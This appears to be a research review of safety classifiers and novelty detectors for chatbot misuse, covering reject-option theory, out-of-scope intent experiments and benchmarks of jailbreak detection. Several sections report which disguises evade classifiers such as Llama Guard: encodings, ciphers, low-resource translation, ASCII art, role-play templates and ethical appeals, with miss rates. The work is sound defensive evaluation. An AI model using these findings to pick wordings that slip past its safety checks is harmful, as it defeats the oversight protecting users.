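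Chow's rule treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If M and F are both 1, the escalation band runs from c to 1 − c, as in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020). With c = 0.2, this is the low-confidence rule with a threshold of 0.8. The band shifts if one error is worse than the other. In the example above, a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, so the band starts at 0.1 per cent.

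Chow's rule is optimal only if the system uses the true q. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in the estimated probabilities make the rule suboptimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds may help if the errors are moderate and differ between classes. They would not help if request B were an attack, because its score is so low that any sensible threshold would let it pass.

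*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Chow's rule deals with ambiguity. For a novel request, the developer can instead set q to the share of attacks among earlier requests with similar novelty scores and apply the same cost rule. Estimating that share requires labels for a sample of flagged traffic, and the share will change if attackers change their behavior.

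### When the review makes mistakes

No real review is perfect. Suppose it passes a share a of the attacks it sees and refuses a share b of the legitimate requests. The expected cost of escalation becomes

c + qaM + (1 − q)bF

and the developer should escalate when

(c + bF) / [(1 − a)M + bF] < q < [(1 − b)F − c] / [(1 − b)F + aM]

If both error rates are zero, this reduces to the earlier band. With the same costs, a review that passes 20 per cent of attacks and refuses 5 per cent of legitimate requests narrows the band from 0.1–90 per cent to about 0.19–4.1 per cent. The upper limit falls so far because refusing a probable attack is safer than sending it to a reviewer who may let it through.

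The next table gives the expected cost per flagged request for the two settings of the label. Both imperfect reviews refuse 5 per cent of legitimate requests.

| Action | f = 1% (0.2% of flagged requests are attacks) | f = 0.05% (3.8% are attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 2.0 | 38.5 |
| Refuse | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Perfect review | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Review that passes 20% of attacks | 1.9 | 9.2 |
| Review that passes 50% of attacks | 2.5 | 20.7 |

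If the review lets half of the attacks through, escalation is no longer the best choice at either setting. The developer should instead ignore the less precise label's flags and refuse the requests that the more precise one flags.

An error rate that high is plausible for novel attacks if the reviewer is a larger classifier trained on the same data. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) proves that, in systems where one model can pass an input to a second, doing so is optimal when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of using it. The first model's uncertainty alone is not a sufficient reason. A second classifier with the same gaps in its training would add cost and delay but catch few of the attacks the first one missed.

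A human reviewer may recognise a harm that no training set contains, but is slow and gets tired. At two minutes each, the roughly 10,000 false alarms per million requests at f = 1 per cent would take about 333 hours to review, compared with 17 hours at f = 0.05 per cent. A label that flags too much may also make the reviewer less reliable, in which case a in the formula would rise with f. Axelsson expected that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would quickly learn to ignore all alarms, including the real ones.

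## Experiments with an explicit unknown label in ordinary text classification

The most direct measurements of a trained unknown label come from a harmless task. A virtual assistant must identify which of a fixed list of actions, called intents, a user wants, such as transferring money or sending a text. Some users ask for things that are not on the list, and researchers call these requests "out of scope".

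### The CLINC150 dataset

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, built a dataset that later papers call CLINC150. It has 22,500 in-scope queries, spread evenly over 150 intents, and 1,200 out-of-scope queries, which fit none of those intents. Crowd workers wrote the queries. Some of the out-of-scope queries were failed attempts to write one for a given intent. For the rest, the team gave workers topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69 per cent of the queries from prompts aimed at out-of-scope material were out of scope, so people who knew all the intents had to check them.

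The out-of-scope queries look much like the in-scope ones because the team collected both in the same way. For example, "Send a text to mom saying I'm on my way" is in scope, but "create a contact labeled mom" is not. Earlier tests usually took their unknowns from a different dataset or from a few withheld classes, so those unknowns were easier to tell apart from the known data.

For each intent, the team used 100 queries for training and 30 for testing, or 15,000 and 4,500 in all. It trained on 100 out-of-scope queries in the main version and 250 in another, and tested on 1,000 out-of-scope queries. The team put all queries from the same out-of-scope prompt into the same part of the data, so that the classifiers could not succeed just by memorising the topics of the training prompts.

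### An extra class, a threshold and a separate classifier

Larson and colleagues tested seven classifiers, from simple word-counting models to BERT, a language model that first learns to predict missing words. They tried three ways of returning "out of scope". The first was to add a 151st label and train it on out-of-scope queries. The second was to train on the 150 intents alone and reject a query if the classifier's probability estimate fell below a threshold. The third was to train a separate classifier to decide whether a query was in scope, and pass only in-scope queries on for sorting by intent.

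The separate classifier had 15,000 in-scope training queries but only 250 out-of-scope ones. To reduce this imbalance, the team either cut the in-scope queries to 1,000 or added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences as out-of-scope examples.

The first number in each cell below is in-scope accuracy, the share of in-scope queries to which the classifier assigned the right intent. The second is out-of-scope recall, the share of out-of-scope queries that it recognised as such, so the miss rate is 100 minus this number. MLP is a small neural network that works on ready-made sentence representations, and Rasa is a toolkit for building assistants.

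| Method | Out-of-scope training data | BERT (%) | MLP (%) | Rasa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 100 queries | 96.9 / 40.3 | 93.5 / 47.4 | 91.5 / 45.3 |
| Extra class | 250 queries | 96.7 / 59.2 | 94.1 / 53.9 | 90.9 / 66.0 |
| Confidence threshold | none | 96.2 / 52.3 | 93.4 / 49.1 | 90.9 / 31.2 |
| Separate classifier, fewer in-scope queries | 250 queries | 94.4 / 46.5 | 90.1 / 52.8 | 87.5 / 37.7 |
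| Separate classifier, Wikipedia added | 250 queries and 14,750 sentences | 96.0 / 40.4 | 92.9 / 32.4 | too large to run |

Rasa had the highest recall in the experiment, at 66 per cent, so every system missed at least a third of the unknowns. Because these classifiers are much weaker than current language models, the comparison between methods is more useful now than the absolute numbers.

With 100 out-of-scope training queries, the extra class caught fewer unknowns than the threshold for six of the seven classifiers. With 250, it caught more for all seven, and in-scope accuracy was at least as high as with the threshold, so the gain did not come from getting more in-scope queries wrong. But this is not quite a comparison at equal false-alarm rates, because in-scope accuracy also counts queries assigned the wrong intent. The threshold may also have been too lenient. The team chose the value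 that scored best on a validation set of 3,000 in-scope and 100 out-of-scope queries. If every query counted equally, missed unknowns had little effect on that score.

The threshold was also less stable. Halving the training data for each intent cut Rasa's recall with a threshold from 31.2 to 1.0 per cent but raised BERT's from 52.3 to 58.9. Classifiers with the extra class usually caught more unknowns after the same cut, probably because out-of-scope queries then made up a larger share of the training data.

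The kind of example mattered as well as the number. Adding Wikipedia sentences raised the separate classifier's recall for three of the simpler models but lowered it for BERT and MLP, possibly because the stronger models learned to recognise encyclopedia prose, which helps little with an unusual request in a user's own words. A developer who filled an unknown class with whatever unusual text was easiest to collect could have the same problem.

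### High accuracy with many missed unknowns

After training that included 250 out-of-scope queries, BERT gave the right intent for 96.7 per cent of in-scope test queries but missed 408 of the 1,000 unknowns. In-scope accuracy excludes the unknowns, so a classifier that never returned "out of scope" could score just as well. BERT's accuracy over all 5,500 test queries was lower, at about 90 per cent, only because unknowns made up 18 per cent of the test. If they had made up 1 query in 10,000, overall accuracy would have been about 96.7 per cent whether BERT caught all of them or none.

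The training data is similarly imbalanced. In the main version, only 100 of the 15,100 training examples were out-of-scope queries, so a classifier that ignored the out-of-scope class would get fewer than 1 per cent of the training examples wrong as a result. Learning to tell the 150 intents apart reduces training error far more, and a classifier can do that using a few typical words for each intent. But an out-of-scope query about adding a contact may contain several of the words that usually signal a text message.

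Larson and colleagues concentrated on recall because they considered false "out of scope" verdicts a smaller problem. After one, the assistant only asks the user to try again or explains what it can do. The in-scope accuracy still puts an upper limit on these false alarms. BERT got 3.3 per cent of the 4,500 in-scope queries wrong, counting both wrong intents and false alarms, so at most about 149 were false alarms. Since BERT caught 592 unknowns, at least about 80 per cent of its "out of scope" verdicts were correct.

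Later researchers often made the task harder by giving the classifier no unknowns to learn from. Both *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) and *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) keep CLINC150's out-of-scope queries out of training. In *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (2025), Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues distinguish "known unknowns", for which a developer has training examples, from "unknown unknowns", for which there are none. The classifier in the 2019 experiment learned its extra class from known unknowns. The test queries came from different prompts than the training queries but were collected the same way, so recall on that class would probably be lower for a kind of request that nobody had thought to collect.

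### Training a language model to answer "unknown"

Chen and colleagues tried to get the benefit of an unknown class without collecting unknown examples. They argue that training a model only on known data, under the assumption that every text has one of the known labels, biases its internal representations. A detector added afterwards relies on those representations, which leads to overconfident predictions on unfamiliar texts.

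UnLLM, a method from Chen and colleagues, makes "unknown" the correct answer during training whenever the list of labels sampled for the prompt leaves out the text's true label. The method also changes the model's internal representations, its logits and how it reaches a verdict.

The CLINC150 query "is rice ok after 3 days in the refrigerator" belongs to the food expiration intent. The model should return that intent when it is on the list of labels, and "unknown" when the list has only banking and travel intents. Because the same text can have different right answers, the model cannot learn "unknown" as a property of certain topics or styles. It has to compare the text with the listed labels. After training, a query from a class the model has never seen should match none of them.

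The method also provides many more "unknown" examples. If each prompt listed 100 of the 150 intents at random, "unknown" would be the correct answer a third of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent in the main CLINC150 experiment. But training the model to reject texts from known classes could also make it reject them when their label is on the list, so the method should be tested on known classes as well as unknown ones.

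Chen and colleagues report that UnLLM consistently outperformed the best earlier methods on six benchmarks. This supports training models directly to answer "unknown", although a method can outperform others and still have a high miss rate. In *BOLT*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods for classifying known texts and rejecting unknown ones, varying the shares of known classes and labelled data. Most of the methods overfitted the training data and had trouble with unseen classes. The team's own lightweight variants, which used large language models, looked promising compared with the earlier methods. Three of the team's four members also worked on UnLLM, so the two papers are not independent evidence for the language-model approach.

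### Unknowns close to the known classes

A banking assistant will rarely mistake a question about football for a request to transfer money, but it has more trouble with a banking request it doesn't support. Sali and Toraman (2025), in *Navigating the Unknown*, study this "near" case, in which the unknown query comes from the same domain as the known ones but has a different intent. They use large language models without further training.

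Singh and Yannakoudakis, in *Few-Shot Open-Set Classification via Reasoning-Aware Decomposition*, tested small language models that had only a few examples of each known class and had to reject examples of unseen classes. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor training them further on labelled examples was enough on its own for reliable results. This matters for misuse screening because developers prefer small models for checks that run on all traffic. But the finding doesn't cover larger classifiers or ones that combine the two techniques, which might do better.

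Another way to create near unknowns is to withhold some intents from a narrow dataset. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* includes Banking77, which has 13,083 customer queries covering 77 banking intents, and treats 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the intents in each dataset as known. At 25 per cent, the classifier is trained on roughly 19 banking intents, and the other 58 or so are unknown. The unknown intents share a subject with the known ones, which is closer to misuse screening, where a new biological attack may share most of its vocabulary with known attacks and with ordinary research. However, the 25 per cent setting is less like misuse screening in that most of the possible intents are unknown.

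The share of requests that are unknown strongly affects the usual scores. The same paper reports F1 separately for known and unknown intents. For unknowns, F1 is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of unknowns caught, and precision, the share of "unknown" verdicts that are correct. If a classifier catches 90 per cent of unknowns and wrongly flags 5 per cent of known requests, its F1 on unknowns is 0.92 when half of all requests are unknown. The same classifier's F1 is about 0.004 when 1 in 10,000 is unknown.

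### How much carries over to misuse screening

At a realistic base rate, BERT's false alarms could far outnumber the attacks it catches. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 were an unknown attack, and BERT kept its 2019 recall of 59.2 per cent and false-alarm rate of at most 3.3 per cent. Among a million requests, it would catch about 59 of the 100 attacks and could flag up to 33,000 legitimate requests, or about 560 for each attack caught. In the original test, it had at most one false alarm for every four unknowns caught.

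Even this calculation counts every "unknown" verdict on an unfamiliar request as a success. That is reasonable for an assistant with 150 intents, which cannot carry out any other request. But a chatbot is supposed to help with almost everything, and most unfamiliar requests it receives are legitimate. Even a label with perfect recall on CLINC150 could therefore flag many harmless requests for each attack.

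The crowd workers also had no reason to disguise their queries. They wrote once and got no feedback, while an attacker can reword a request until it passes. With a recall of 59.2 per cent, an attacker who tried five wordings would get at least one through 93 per cent of the time if the classifier's errors were independent. The true figure could be lower, because errors on similar wordings are probably correlated and a developer may close the account after the first flag. It could also be higher, because an attacker learns from each refusal.

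CLINC150 is a useful model of attacks that are new in content, because its unknown queries are in ordinary language and resemble the known ones. None of them are disguised, so the dataset is much less informative about attacks that are new in form.

UnLLM's training method would need some changes before a misuse classifier could use it. With 150 narrow labels, a developer can leave out 50 and still show the model a varied list. With only "benign" and "misuse", removing a label leaves at most one, so the model would be trained to reject each label on its own but never both at once. The developer could divide the training data into many narrower labels, one for each kind of attack and each kind of legitimate use. Known attacks already come with some categories, but a list of legitimate uses would have to cover nearly everything people ask a chatbot, and the model would tend to answer "unknown"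 to whatever the list left out.

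## How much safety classifiers miss when the attack is unfamiliar

Widely used safety classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard return only "safe" or "unsafe". In published tests on unfamiliar attacks, such two-label classifiers missed anywhere from none to more than 97 per cent of the attacks. This miss rate limits how many extra attacks an unknown label could catch.

### Holding out one type of jailbreak at a time

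*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* reports the lowest miss rates. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues trained classifiers to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, starting with about 1,500 jailbreaks and 13,700 ordinary prompts from public collections. They added variety by translating prompts into Spanish and back, then replacing some words with synonyms.

The best classifier was a BERT model fine-tuned on this data. When the test set contained the same types of jailbreak as the training set, the classifier missed an average of 1.7 per cent of jailbreaks over 30 runs. Its accuracy of 98.4 per cent implies a false-alarm rate of roughly 1.5 per cent.

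The team then held out, one at a time, the five types with enough examples.

| Held-out type | Family | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| The model should play a character | Pretending | 4% |
| The model should act as a superior model | Privilege escalation | 0% |
| The user invokes special access rights | Privilege escalation | 0% |
| The model should simulate being jailbroken | Privilege escalation | 4% |
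| Breaking the rules is morally right | Ethical appeal | 8% |

Three of the five jailbreak types belong to one family. When Hawkins and colleagues held out one of these, the other two stayed in the training data, which they give as their reason for the near-perfect results. The ethical appeals were the least similar to the other jailbreaks, with no related type in the training data, and the classifier missed them almost five times as often as it missed known types.

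Even 8 per cent may be too low for a truly new strategy, because the labels used to separate the types contained errors. The team labelled a small share of the jailbreaks by hand, including only 10 ethical appeals, and trained further classifiers to label the rest. These were right a little over 80 per cent of the time. Their errors make the test easier, because an overlooked ethical appeal stays in the training data, where it makes the held-out type less new, and another jailbreak mislabelled as an ethical appeal adds a familiar prompt to the test set.

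A lower threshold might have caught some of the missed 8 per cent, because the classifier scored nearly all ethical appeals above nearly all ordinary prompts (AUC 0.99). An unknown label might therefore not be the best remedy for these misses.

Jailbreaks in the data often mentioned OpenAI, ethics or guidelines, and the team suggests that explicit discussion of the model and its rules could be a sign of a jailbreak. A plainly worded question about a new kind of harm would not include such discussion.

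### Rewriting requests that the classifier already catches

Another way to measure the effect of unfamiliar form is to rewrite harmful requests and count how many the classifier still catches. Before building AdaptiveGuard, Yang and colleagues did this with 100 harmful requests and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard. It caught 72 when the requests were in plain English, 50 when they were inside a template of innocent-looking instructions, 20 when they were embedded in program code, and 12 when they were in a standard character encoding.

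The harm was the same each time, so the change in form must have caused the drop. With only 100 requests, each percentage could be off by up to about 10 points, but most of the drops are much larger. The test included no benign requests, so it didn't measure false alarms, and a classifier that called everything unsafe would have scored 100 per cent.

The same team ran a much larger test in *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), applying ten attack techniques to each of 1,879 harmful requests to produce 18,790 rewritten prompts. Llama Guard caught 81.64 per cent of the plain requests and 57.48 per cent of the rewritten ones. The detection rate of OpenAI's moderation service, a safety classifier that developers can call over the internet, fell from 76.64 to 39.19 per cent.

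Llama Guard's detection rate fell much more for some techniques than for others. It caught 2.55 and 4.84 per cent of the prompts in two simple encodings, and 32.73 per cent of those translated into a language with relatively little training data. Each technique contributed the same number of prompts, so the other seven must have averaged about 76 per cent, only 5 points below the rate for plain requests. The two encodings and the translation, which made the text unreadable to an English-language classifier, account for about 85 per cent of the drop in the average.

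Yang and colleagues added programs that recognise those three disguises and turn the text back into English before Llama Guard classifies it, which alone raised detection from 57.65 to 76.23 per cent. They also trained Llama Guard further on 940 of the rewritten prompts, and the two changes together raised detection to 94.05 per cent. That figure does not measure performance on unfamiliar attacks, because the training prompts used the same ten techniques as the test prompts and the decoding programs targeted three of them.

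The gain in detection also seems to have come with more false alarms. The paper reports a combined score, the square root of the product of the detection rate and the share of safe prompts that pass. From this score, Llama Guard appears to have flagged about 0.1 per cent of 2,000 ordinary instructions, and the improved system about 1.1 per cent. None of those instructions was encoded or translated, so neither figure covers the legitimate users most likely to trigger a false alarm.

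### Public prompts and newly written ones

Attackers can also leave the text readable and change the story around the request. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available safety classifiers on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Most of the new prompts presented a harmful aim as academic research, company business or security testing.

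Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0 per cent, but only 33.8 per cent on the new ones. Young reports that every classifier's accuracy fell and suggests that some may have been trained on the public prompts, though he says the data cannot prove this.

The different shares of benign prompts in the two sets also exaggerate the gap. About 38 per cent of the public prompts were benign, compared with 7 per cent of the new ones. A classifier that passes nearly everything therefore gets many public prompts right and almost no new ones, even if it detects attacks equally badly in both sets. The next table gives results for the harmful prompts alone, calculated from Young's accuracy figures. The ranges cover every possible result on the ten benign prompts in the new set.

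| Classifier | Accuracy, public / new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new | Benign prompts passed, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% / 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% / 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% / 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 88.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% / 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 65.7% |
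| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% / 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 97.3% |

The three classifiers that were best at detecting harmful public prompts caught a much smaller share of the new ones. Llama Guard's detection did not fall much, and its 26-point drop in accuracy comes almost entirely from the smaller share of benign prompts in the new set. Young singles out Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B for coping best with new attacks, but its detection was already low on public prompts. It caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and correctly passed only two thirds of the benign ones.

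Some of the new prompts are also debatable as attacks. They include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix and a request from an apprentice locksmith to explain lockpicking. Young classed both as borderline cases that the classifiers were supposed to refuse, and the classifiers let through 88 per cent of that group. Many developers would want such questions allowed, so the measured miss rate on new prompts is probably too high.

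### Specialised classifiers and general models

If a classifier fails because it has learned a narrow set of patterns, a model with broader knowledge might do better. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested this idea in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* with the BELLS benchmark, which has 990 direct requests, split equally between benign, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised ones. They compared specialised products with general language models, which they asked only to answer 1 for harmful or 0 for benign.

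| System | Direct harmful requests caught | Disguised harmful requests caught | Direct benign requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked to judge | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

The paper's summary table appears to have the headings of its two detection columns swapped. The order here follows the paper's breakdown by type of harm, in which LLM Guard caught almost no direct requests. Of the 30 direct requests about hacking and 30 about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, LLM Guard caught none and GPT-4 caught all but one.

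LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are designed to detect jailbreaks, so their makers might not expect them to catch a plainly worded harmful request. But their results show that a classifier can catch some disguised attacks without recognising harm. In *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, Mariaccia and colleagues found that both did well on some elaborate jailbreaks but failed on simple encodings. The team's blog post of the same name adds that some products flagged every question placed in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

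GPT-4 had a small advantage because the team used it for the first round of labelling, though people reviewed the borderline and harmful prompts. The tests also date from January and February 2025, and both kinds of system have since changed.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a successor benchmark, partly reverses this result. It tested 33 systems, including newer general models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On direct harmful requests, the specialised classifier Qwen3Guard now led, with 94.9 per cent detection and no false alarms. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5 per cent and flagged 0.3 per cent of benign requests. The difference in detection was not statistically significant. Specialised classifiers were also several times faster.

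General models kept an advantage on disguised requests, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. They also had higher median detection on three of the four jailbreak datasets. But nearly every system still failed against an old technique that draws words as pictures made of typed characters. The median system caught 11.6 per cent of these attacks, and the two detectors that did catch them also flagged most of the benign prompts in the same format.

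### Rewording a request without disguising it

An attacker's simplest option is to reword a request. Waibl and colleagues measured the effect of rewording almost by accident. They had used an uncensored model, based on one from Mistral, to write 380 of their 1,100 direct harmful requests. In the first run, a small Mistral model asked to judge requests caught about 97 per cent of the whole set, far more than any other system. They suspected that it recognised the writing style of a related model, so they had a third, unrelated model paraphrase the 380 requests.

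The small model's detection rate fell from 97 to 94 per cent. Only 380 requests had been reworded, so the rate on those fell by about 9 percentage points. No other system's score changed materially. For most of the systems, new wording alone had little effect on detection when the request stayed in plain English and its aim stayed obvious. However, the team reworded the requests to remove a style and did not search for the wording most likely to evade detection, as an attacker would.

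The team did not paraphrase any benign requests in that set, so this comparison does not measure false alarms. Its jailbreak tests come closer to measuring them. For the main one, the team applied the same rewriting methods to 620 harmful requests and 100 benign ones, and counted a disguised benign request as benign. Across the jailbreak datasets, the median specialised detector flagged 50.4 per cent of disguised benign requests, compared with 14.2 per cent for the median general model. Lakera Guard caught 95.3 per cent of disguised attacks, the most of any system, but it also flagged 81.9 per cent of disguised benign requests, so it was responding largely to the disguise.

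These rates are far higher than a developer would see across all traffic, because few people ask for a recipe inside a jailbreak template. A developer might reasonably choose to flag everything in some of these formats. That is harder to justify for translation, because one of the rewriting methods puts the request into a language with little training data, and people who speak that language have good reason to use it. A novelty detector that measures distance in form would probably flag their requests too.

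### Why the estimates differ so much

Similarity to the training data explains much of the spread in miss rates. The BERT classifier was trained on hundreds of jailbreaks that resembled the held-out ones in language, length and origin. Encoded requests share almost no words with an English training set, and Llama Guard missed more than 95 per cent of the requests in two encodings. Ethical appeals and translated requests fall between these extremes in both similarity and miss rate.

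Classifiers do not always miss unfamiliar text. Waibl and colleagues wrote or generated about 60 per cent of their direct harmful requests themselves, and Qwen3Guard still caught 94.9 per cent of the full set. It caught about a third of Young's new prompts. Young's prompts were probably hard largely because they were ambiguous, not just because they were new. They often had a plausible innocent reading, while Waibl and colleagues kept only clearly harmful requests. Waibl and colleagues also ran Qwen3Guard in a strict mode that counts "controversial" requests as harmful.

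Researchers also disagree about what counts as an attack. Hawkins and colleagues took their jailbreaks mainly from a public collection of prompts shared online, and Young drew 500 of his prompts from the same collection. One of these prompts tells the model to become an amoral character with no restrictions, but does not yet ask for anything harmful. The BERT classifier learned to label such prompts as jailbreaks. A safety classifier that judges how harmful a request is is less likely to flag them, and Young's ten classifiers let through an average of 46 per cent of the prompts from this collection. Part of the difference between that figure and BERT's 1.7 per cent therefore arises because the classifiers had different tasks.

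Tests also differ in how strictly they ensure that the attacks are unseen. Hawkins and colleagues removed the held-out type from the training data, apart from labelling errors. In DecipherGuard, Yang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, which another company had trained. They cite its developers' statement that the training data contained no jailbreaks, but that statement comes from the paper on the original Llama Guard. If version 3 was trained on some jailbreaks, its miss rate on unseen ones could be higher than the tests suggest.

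Larger models do not always catch more harmful prompts. BERT, with 110 million parameters, did far better than Llama Guard, with 8 billion, on the task BERT had been trained for. In Young's test, the smaller version of Llama Guard 3 caught 57.6 per cent of all harmful prompts and the larger one 21.8 per cent. However, the smaller one correctly passed only 64.1 per cent of benign prompts, compared with 97.3 per cent for the larger, so it may simply have been more prone to label any prompt unsafe. Waibl and colleagues found that newer or larger general models rarely caught more disguised attacks than others in the same family, but usually raised fewer false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 77.7 per cent of disguised attacks and flagged 14.4 per cent of disguised benign requests, compared with 76.6 and 25.6 per cent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5.

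### Which of these misses a label could reach

The number of false alarms an unknown label raises for each extra attack it catches depends heavily on the estimated miss rate. Suppose again that 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, and that the label catches half of the missed attacks and flags an extra 1 per cent of legitimate requests. It would then raise about 2,500 false alarms per extra attack caught at the 8 per cent miss rate for ethical appeals, about 470 at the 42.5 per cent rate from the larger Llama Guard test, and about 230 at the 88 per cent rate for encoded requests in the smaller test. Each figure assumes that every attack is of the kind tested. In real traffic, many attacks will be familiar and the average miss rate will be lower.

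The label is also unlikely to catch half of the missed attacks in every case. Encoded text is easy to recognise as unusual, so a novelty detector might catch nearly all of it, but for the same reason a developer may not need one. Simple decoding programs recovered more than half of the detection that Llama Guard had lost to rewriting, without any new training. An unknown label would be more useful for formats that have no decoder.

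Young's prompts are the harder case. A distance score would help little with them because they are in ordinary professional English, and a researcher or security tester could send many of them word for word. These tests also provide little evidence about attacks with new content, since they mostly put familiar kinds of harm into unfamiliar forms.

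## Experiments that add a novelty detector to a safety classifier

Many of the attacks that safety classifiers miss differ greatly from the training data, so a distance score should flag them. Several teams have tested this by running a novelty detector alongside a working classifier. In the best results, the detectors flagged nearly all unseen jailbreaks, but the false-alarm rates depend heavily on which harmless requests each team used for testing.

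### AdaptiveGuard's test on ten attack techniques

Yang and colleagues developed AdaptiveGuard with Transurban, a toll-road operator that runs a customer-service chatbot. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, to label prompts safe or unsafe, using 19,138 examples from Aegis, a public safety dataset. They kept only prompts shorter than 100 characters, to match the typical length of queries to Transurban's chatbot.

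A separate set of 17,176 jailbreak prompts from another public collection, JailbreakV-28k, shaped the energy score. After training, the team flagged a prompt as unfamiliar if its Mahalanobis distance exceeded the 99th percentile of distances in the training data.

To create jailbreaks for the test, the team rewrote 1,050 unsafe Aegis prompts using ten attack techniques, including role-play templates, program code, ciphers and translation into Zulu, with 105 prompts for each technique. Another 954 Aegis prompts, left unmodified, served as the familiar examples. The detector flagged 95.5 per cent of the jailbreaks, and 96.8 per cent of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. Distance worked better as a novelty score than three alternatives, including the energy score that the extra training had targeted.

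The paper does not give a false-alarm rate, but these figures imply a rate of about 3.5 per cent. The detector flagged about 0.955 × 1,050 = 1,003 jailbreaks. If these made up 96.8 per cent of all flags, there were about 1,036 flags, including about 33 false alarms among the 954 familiar prompts. The paper later reports 992 flagged jailbreaks, which would lower the detection rate to 94.5 per cent but still leave about 33 false alarms.

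A 99th-percentile threshold should flag about 1 per cent of prompts that score like the training data. The actual rate was more than three times as high, even though the test prompts came from the same dataset. One likely reason is that a network fits its training prompts more tightly than new ones. A developer who sets a threshold this way should measure the false-alarm rate again on new requests.

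The 3.5 per cent false-alarm rate covers all 954 familiar prompts, 640 of which were unsafe. Flagging an unsafe prompt does little harm, since the classifier is supposed to block it anyway. The rate on the 314 safe prompts could be anywhere from zero, if all 33 false alarms fell on unsafe prompts, to 10.5 per cent, if they all fell on safe ones. If it were 3.5 per cent, with 1 attack in 10,000 requests and a 40 per cent miss rate, the detector would flag about 900 legitimate requests for each extra attack it caught.

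### Attack families and prompt length

The ten techniques count as unseen only if none of them appear in the 17,176 auxiliary jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues do not list the techniques in that collection or report removing any. At least two of the ten, AIM and DAN, are role-play templates that people were already sharing in 2023, a year before the collection appeared, so it could easily contain them or close variants.

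Overlap is less of a concern for the ciphers and the translation if the collection lacks them, but the paper reports detection only for all ten techniques combined. The later update experiment used about 100 flagged prompts for each technique, which suggests that the detector caught most prompts of each kind. A cleaner test would remove one technique at a time from the auxiliary jailbreaks, as Hawkins and colleagues did with the training data for their BERT classifier. Training without any auxiliary jailbreaks would also show how much the detector depends on them.

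The network could also have learned to separate familiar prompts from auxiliary jailbreaks largely by length. Every familiar prompt in the training data had fewer than 100 characters, or roughly 17 words. Yang and colleagues describe no such limit for the auxiliary jailbreaks, and a role-play template can run to several paragraphs.

Prompt length would not reveal every technique. A simple cipher leaves the length unchanged, and translation usually changes it only a little. The detector probably recognised those prompts by their unfamiliar strings of letters. But length might explain most of the detection of templates and program code. The team could have checked this by comparing the detector with a rule that flags every prompt over 100 characters. If that rule did about as well on the templates, the distance score would add little to their detection.

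If length is a large part of what the detector measures, its false-alarm rate would be far above 3.5 per cent on a general chatbot, where people often paste in emails, contracts and code. A detector that flags long questions might be tolerable on a toll-road chatbot, which receives few of them.

### Learning from flagged prompts

AdaptiveGuard also retrains its classifier on the prompts it flags. It uses LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small number of added parameters. For each attack technique, Yang and colleagues used about half of the flagged jailbreaks for updates, one prompt at a time, and held back 50 to measure progress. AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard updated the same way. Both took longer on encoded text and Zulu.

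Every prompt in these updates was an attack, so a classifier could do well on the held-back prompts by learning to label everything unsafe. The team tested for this by measuring F1 on the 954 familiar prompts after the updates. AdaptiveGuard scored 85 per cent and the larger Llama Guard scored 80 per cent. Since two thirds of these prompts were unsafe, a classifier that labelled all 954 unsafe would also score about 80 per cent, assuming that F1 treats "unsafe" as the class to detect. When the team updated all of AdaptiveGuard's parameters instead of using LoRA, the model caught every held-back jailbreak, but its F1 on familiar prompts was 80 per cent for all ten techniques, which is what a classifier that blocks nearly everything would score.

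A score of 85 per cent is better but does not show how many safe prompts the updated classifier blocked. The same score could come from catching 74 per cent of unsafe prompts and blocking no safe ones, or from catching all unsafe prompts and blocking 71 per cent of safe ones.

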